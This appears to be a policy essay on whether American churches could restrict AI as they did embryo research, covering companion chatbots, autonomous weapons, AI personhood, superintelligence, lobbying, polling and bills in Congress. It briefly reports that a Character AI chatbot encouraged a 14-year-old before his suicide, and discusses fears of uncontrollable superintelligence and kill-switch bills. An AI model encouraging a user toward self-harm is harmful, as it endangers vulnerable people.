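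A general ban on AI would also take away tools that believers value. Boyd describes Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame, a Catholic university, who uses one AI tool to describe her surroundings and another to write practice problems that her screen reader can handle. Her case suggests that AI is more like IVF, which had grateful users to defend it, than like stem-cell research in 2001.

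But biotechnology was a broad field too. Mills lists genetic engineering, end-of-life care, human enhancement and research on dangerous pathogens among the questions it raises. The religious campaigns of the early 2000s concentrated on the destruction and cloning of embryos rather than trying to ban the whole field. So the breadth of AI is a good reason to doubt that churches will campaign against AI in general, but they could still campaign against a particular use.

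### Chatbots as companions to children

Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or lover, are the closest of the possible targets to the embryo, because a campaign against offering them to children can name a victim, a product and a company. Boyd sees "an emerging social consensus" that companies shouldn't offer them to children, and describes the death of Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at 14 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character AI. The chatbot had encouraged him in its last reply. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, and the case was settled before trial.

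A law could set a minimum age for any product that a company sells as a companion. General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. Boyd describes two adults who fell in love with ChatGPT, and a teenager could do the same. Lawmakers would therefore have to restrict certain behavior, such as flirting with a minor, in every chatbot. They would also need better age checks than those of the companion services Candy AI and Nomi AI, which ask users to state that they are 18 but not to prove it. They would probably want to exempt tools such as Stanford's Noora, which helps people with autism practice conversation.

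Believers seem to agree about the danger. *Image and Artifact*, a Protestant statement in 24 articles, denies that intimacy with a machine is communion and warns against trading real neighbors for it. The Southern Baptists' Brentwood Statement makes a similar point about counseling. Neither text asks for a law, though, and many nonreligious people share the concern about children. That should make a law easier to pass but hard to credit to religious opposition. The agreement also doesn't extend to adults. Boyd quotes Celeste, a twice-divorced woman of 66 who is happy with her chatbot boyfriend but thinks children shouldn't have one, and leaves open whether anyone should interfere with her choice.

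### Weapons that kill without a human decision

Leo writes that any technology that allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict. The evangelical leaders who signed the 2019 statement deny that anyone can delegate "moral culpability in war" to AI. That denial alone would keep the blame for a killing on people without banning the weapon, but the same article calls for human oversight or review of lethal action. Catholics and Southern Baptists could probably agree on a rule that a person must decide whether to kill. They would agree less about war itself. The 2019 signers accept AI in war under just-war principles, while Leo thinks that the theory of just war "must be overcome", apart from legitimate defense in the strictest sense.

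The destruction of an embryo was much easier to identify than a weapon that leaves too little to human judgment. A treaty could define a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human decision, but it is difficult to decide how much a human has to do. According to Boyd, the Israeli system Lavender and the American system Maven both left the choice to fire with a person, but news reports suggest that Maven's operators have nowhere near enough time to check the machine's information. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would permit both systems.

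### Legal personhood for AI

Of all these targets, legal personhood would be the easiest to draft a law against, since one sentence could provide that no AI system may own property, sue or hold rights. Believers are also nearly unanimous on the doctrine behind such a law. *Image and Artifact* denies that "any convention of law or society" can make a machine a person in the sense that God's creatures are. The Brentwood drafters insist that Christians must not blur the line between humanity and machine, and Leo holds that AI has no moral conscience or capacity for relationship.

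But the doctrine doesn't settle the legal question. Courts already treat companies as persons without supposing they have souls, and a believer could accept a similar status for AI as a convenience. *Image and Artifact* leaves the details of legislation to lawmakers. A ban on such a status would change little as long as few people want AI to have rights, though for that reason it might pass as easily as the law against fetus farming did.

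### Superintelligence as an idol

Some believers see the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as idolatry. *Image and Artifact* ranks idolatry and deception as the gravest dangers of AI and compares the hope of engineering immortality to "a tower of Babel raised in silicon". But it places the sin in the people who trust a machine as they should trust only God. People could trust an ordinary chatbot that way, or use a far more powerful system without doing so. A law can't forbid misplaced trust, and the First Amendment would stop Congress from outlawing idolatry as such. To limit what companies build, legislators would need a different definition, perhaps a ceiling on computing power or on tested abilities, and would have to defend it on grounds such as safety.

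The doctrine also does not lead all believers to the same policy. Leo's statement that humanity must never be "surpassed" could support a ban. The Southern Baptist Convention resolved in 2023 that no technology "will ever be able to usurp the sovereignty and power of God", which some Southern Baptists may take as a reason to stay calm. That belief offered no such reassurance about embryos, which could die in a laboratory however secure God's rule was. Believers who want to stop superintelligence would probably have to argue from what it might do to people, and churches have no special authority on that question.

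## Do religious groups have the organization, voters and means to restrict AI?

Religious groups lobbied harder over AI in 2025 and 2026 than the mild tone of their official statements suggests. They wrote to Congress and the president, helped draft a bill on chatbots, and joined campaigns that secular safety groups had started. So far they have done better at protecting state AI laws than at getting federal ones passed.

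### Defending state laws

Congress has passed no general law regulating AI, so most restrictions come from the states. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block those laws through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium, from a budget bill. By November Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) describes a letter in which 43 faith leaders asked Congress to keep preemption out of the annual defense bill. The final bill did not include it.

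Some of this work went through the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders. Michael Toscano, a Catholic at the Institute for Family Studies, runs it with Brad Littlejohn. The network's members wrote and circulated letters against preemption. They also worked privately with the team at *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, which campaigned against the moratorium.

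It is hard to say how much difference the faith leaders made, because governors and state attorneys general from both parties also objected, and a 99–1 vote can't be credited to any one group. Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one, as both sides of the cloning debate found in the Senate.

The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws isn't over, either. Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*. Six months later, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a proposal to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC was still contesting preemption in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends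 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### A bill on companion chatbots

The network has most clearly influenced a bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, that would stop companies from offering AI companions to minors. Chow reports that a working group from the network shaped the final text. A separate coalition, which included the National Association of Evangelicals, urged the House to restrict chatbots. Religious lobbyists have influenced the details of legislation on AI companions more than on any other AI issue.

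Chow's article draws on interviews with the network's two leaders, who have an incentive to think it is influential. Hawley introduced the bill in October 2025, but the Catholic bishops were still asking Congress to protect children online the following September.

Other religious efforts asked for less. In October 2025 the evangelical association's president, Walter Kim, joined leaders of several faiths at the Vatican to sign a statement on AI ethics. Kim (2026), in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, says the statement sets out five principles, beginning with accuracy. Few AI companies would object to accuracy, and the principles would need much more work before a legislator could use them. Kim was still making the general case for them in a newspaper essay in July 2026.

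### Pastors ask Trump for mandatory testing

In May 2026, the conservative group Humans First organized the boldest demand, a letter to Trump with more than 60 signatures. The signers asked for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release, and compared the risks to those of nuclear materials and aircraft, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). About three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

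Most of the letter's case was about security. The signers worried about bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets, and complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. More than half of the signers were pastors, but the better-known ones were political activists. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that one of them worked for the Future of Life Institute.

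Trump gave them the testing but did not make it mandatory. He postponed one order in May because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, then signed another on June 2. The signed order lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. It explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, who had left the White House but still advised it, with keeping the scheme voluntary.

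The letter may have had little influence even on the voluntary testing. On the day it became public, the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) noted that Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models.

Secular AI-safety groups are involved in several of these efforts. The Future of Life Institute hosts the text of an evangelical letter to Trump from May 2025, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety lobby, published the 43 faith leaders' letter. ARI's spokesman told Chow that faith leaders are useful because some members of Congress, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith". Churches and anti-abortion groups set the agenda in the stem-cell campaign and looked for secular allies, whereas on AI the secular groups are often the ones looking for religious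 allies. That gives pastors an easy way into the debate, but makes it harder to tell how much of the religious effort would continue without the secular groups.

### The Catholic bishops start to lobby

The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) had the best lobbying operation in the stem-cell fight, and it has begun to build one for AI. In June 2025 several of its committee chairmen sent Congress a letter of principles and recommendations, described in USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. On September 16, 2026, the conference's board created a task force under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, in Silicon Valley. The same day, over a dozen bishops went to Capitol Hill to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and laws to protect children online, according to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial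 Intelligence* (2026).

The conference named the task force's members in October. In November Cantú told the bishops' annual meeting that the group would help lobby lawmakers, monitor AI's effect on jobs and collect advice on good practice, as Crux's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026) reports. The bishops also changed their investment guidelines to rule out companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. Other Catholic institutions follow these guidelines, so the change could affect more than the conference's own investments, but each investor will have to decide which companies to exclude.

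The bishops could draw on decades of anti-abortion campaigning in the stem-cell debate, but their work on AI is new. Cantú said in a video that bishops "don't know much" about technology, though they are "learning quickly". In public statements they have asked for guardrails without naming a bill that would create them, so parishioners have no specific measure to call their senators about. If the task force picks a bill, the bishops already have the offices and contacts to campaign for it.

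### Believers who don't want AI slowed

George W. Bush largely agreed with the religious opponents of embryo research. But Trump opposes regulating AI, and white evangelicals are among his most loyal voters. In September 2026 he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A week later he told the United Nations that he planned to encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

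House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position, saying that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Johnson is a Southern Baptist and a former trustee of the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, which organized the 2019 evangelical statement on AI. A politician with his background would almost certainly have sided with the churches on embryo research.

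Some religious leaders have tried to support AI while warning against some forms of it. In the May 2025 letter, quoted in Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, the ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote that they wanted useful AI but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed. Yet the signers told Trump that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, according to Fox News. They called him "the AI President" and attributed his return to office to divine providence, The Christian Post reports. They also asked for an advisory council. A president could easily accept their praise without acting on their warning.

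Distrust of federal power divides conservatives further. Opponents of preemption want to leave states free to act, while Humans First wants the federal government to approve models before anyone can use them. Congress could do both by setting a minimum and letting states add to it, but believers who fear federal interference may support state laws and still oppose federal approval. Littlejohn told Chow that conservative Christians had cared most about Trump's fight against censorship and were only now realizing that AI was the bigger battle. People who have just fought government pressure on social-media companies may not want a federal agency to decide which chatbots are safe.

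Christian language can be used to argue against AI regulation as well as for it. The investor Peter Thiel, whom no church backs, has lectured on the antichrist and suggested that such a figure might use fear of AI to gain power. Andrea Sparks, who campaigns in Texas against the online exploitation of children, told Chow that Thiel's comments "blew my mind".

### Working with the companies

Churches also work with AI companies, which they never did with embryo researchers. Vatican officials have met technologists at the closed-door Minerva Dialogues every year since 2016. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* cites the writer Elias Wachtel, who thinks the exchange may help Silicon Valley repair its reputation. A co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took part in the launch of Pope Leo's encyclical. In 2026 Anthropic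 also held a series of meetings with religious leaders on how its models could draw on different wisdom traditions (Deseret News, 2026). On the day the American bishops created their task force, they met representatives of several technology firms and hoped to contribute to "the moral foundation of AI models".

The Catholic Church also uses AI. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches in Rome, warns about AI companions and has counseled Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, but he also advises Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism. Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America and one of the task force's three academic consultants, wants human beings to stay at the center of health care "even as we use" AI to improve it. Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients each day, so the bishops have a practical interest in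 medical AI that works, whereas no diocese depended on embryonic stem cells.

These ties probably make a campaign against AI itself less likely, but churches could still support limits, because many people in the industry want them too. By September 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to Christian (2026), in *Experts*. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company built Magisterium AI, called the industry's warnings "overdue". Bishops who favor limits on AI can quote experts who agree with them, whereas religious opponents of stem-cell research in 2001 had to argue against the experts, because most stem-cell scientists wanted more freedom.

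### Many worried voters, but few votes

Most Americans also worry about AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI and the protection of workers a high priority. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

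But neither party has gained much from this. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither, so a voter worried about AI has no obvious party to support. Labow gives no results by religion. White evangelicals are roughly a quarter of the electorate and mostly vote Republican, so the figure for Republicans is the closest guide to their views, though a poor one. The Lifeway survey of Protestant churchgoers asked about AI's influence on Christianity, not about whether the government should restrict AI.

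Concern in a poll is also weak evidence of how people vote. Gallup's abortion question measures whether that single issue decides votes, whereas AP-NORC asked only for opinions about AI. The results of the November 2026 midterms don't suggest that many people voted on AI. It was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with economics, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026). Fear of losing work to AI may be part of that concern, but it would be hard to separate from worries about prices and wages.

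Data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are a partial exception. Large majorities of voters opposed having one built in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). That gives local politicians a reason to refuse permits, which could slow the industry. But people who object to the noise or the electricity bill may still like chatbots, and their objection doesn't depend on religious belief.

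Few people voted on stem cells alone either, but opponents of that research had the support of the anti-abortion movement. Critics of AI have no comparable movement yet. Concern about child safety might grow into one, but both parties already say they support child safety, so a candidate can't easily lose votes over it.

Churches that try to mobilize voters may also meet resistance. Pew Research Center found that 66 percent of Americans want churches to stay out of politics. Pew asked about politics in general, though, and people may make exceptions for causes they like.

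### No research money to withhold

Bush could limit stem-cell research by withholding federal funding. A president can't limit the most advanced AI that way, because private companies and their investors pay for it. Cutting federal research grants would hurt universities but barely affect the leading laboratories. The 2001 compromise let privately funded stem-cell research continue. Religious groups can't settle for a similar compromise on AI, because privately funded development is what worries them.

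The president can restrict AI companies without a new law. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Earlier that year the administration had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for any lawful purpose. In September Trump boasted that he had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. A president who shared the churches' concerns could use some of these powers on their behalf, though the powers exist to protect national security and would be poorly suited to regulating chatbots that flirt with teenagers. The next president could also reverse the restrictions, as Obama did with Bush's limit on stem-cell funding.

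A lasting restriction would need an act of Congress, and the presidential veto, which protected Bush's limit on stem-cell funding, is now an obstacle to restricting AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but their bills would have to survive a veto from Trump, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will produce a light-touch law. To pass anything stronger without Trump's signature, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. Conservative Christians could help win those votes, since they are among the few advocates of regulation whom those Republicans have reason to fear.

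### Where the bills stand

Congress can pass a law about AI when the law targets a narrow enough harm. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of broader AI bills by September 2026, but none seemed to have enough support to pass (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Roll Call).

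| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), House | Make developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks; block state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced; some safety advocates and Democrats oppose the preemption |
| Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D), Senate | Details not released in September | Under negotiation |
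| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), Senate | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Introduced |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R), House | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the government order shutdowns | Introduced |
| Sanders (I), Senate, and Casar (D), House | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Introduced in September; not law |

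Religious support for these bills is thin and mostly indirect. The Institute for Family Studies, where Toscano works, signed a letter to Senate leaders on September 16 that asked for binding federal standards, independent audits and no loss of strong state laws. Most of the other signers were secular groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. ARI (2026) published the letter and also signed it. The letter's demands would be a reason to oppose the Obernolte–Trahan bill as it stands. The 43 faith leaders had objected to preemption a year earlier, so they would probably oppose the bill's preemption provision too.

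The Sanders–Casar ban comes closest to addressing what evangelical ministers told Trump in 2025 that they feared, a machine smarter than people that nobody can control. But the ministers wanted AI to keep accelerating, and the bill would pause it. Few evangelical leaders would choose its sponsors, a democratic socialist and a progressive Democrat, as allies. Sanders and Bannon both spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September, so the left and the populist right are at least willing to appear together. That alliance is wider than any that American opponents of embryo research had, and it resembles the German one. The Catholic bishops went to Capitol Hill the day after the assembly and asked for guardrails rather than a ban.
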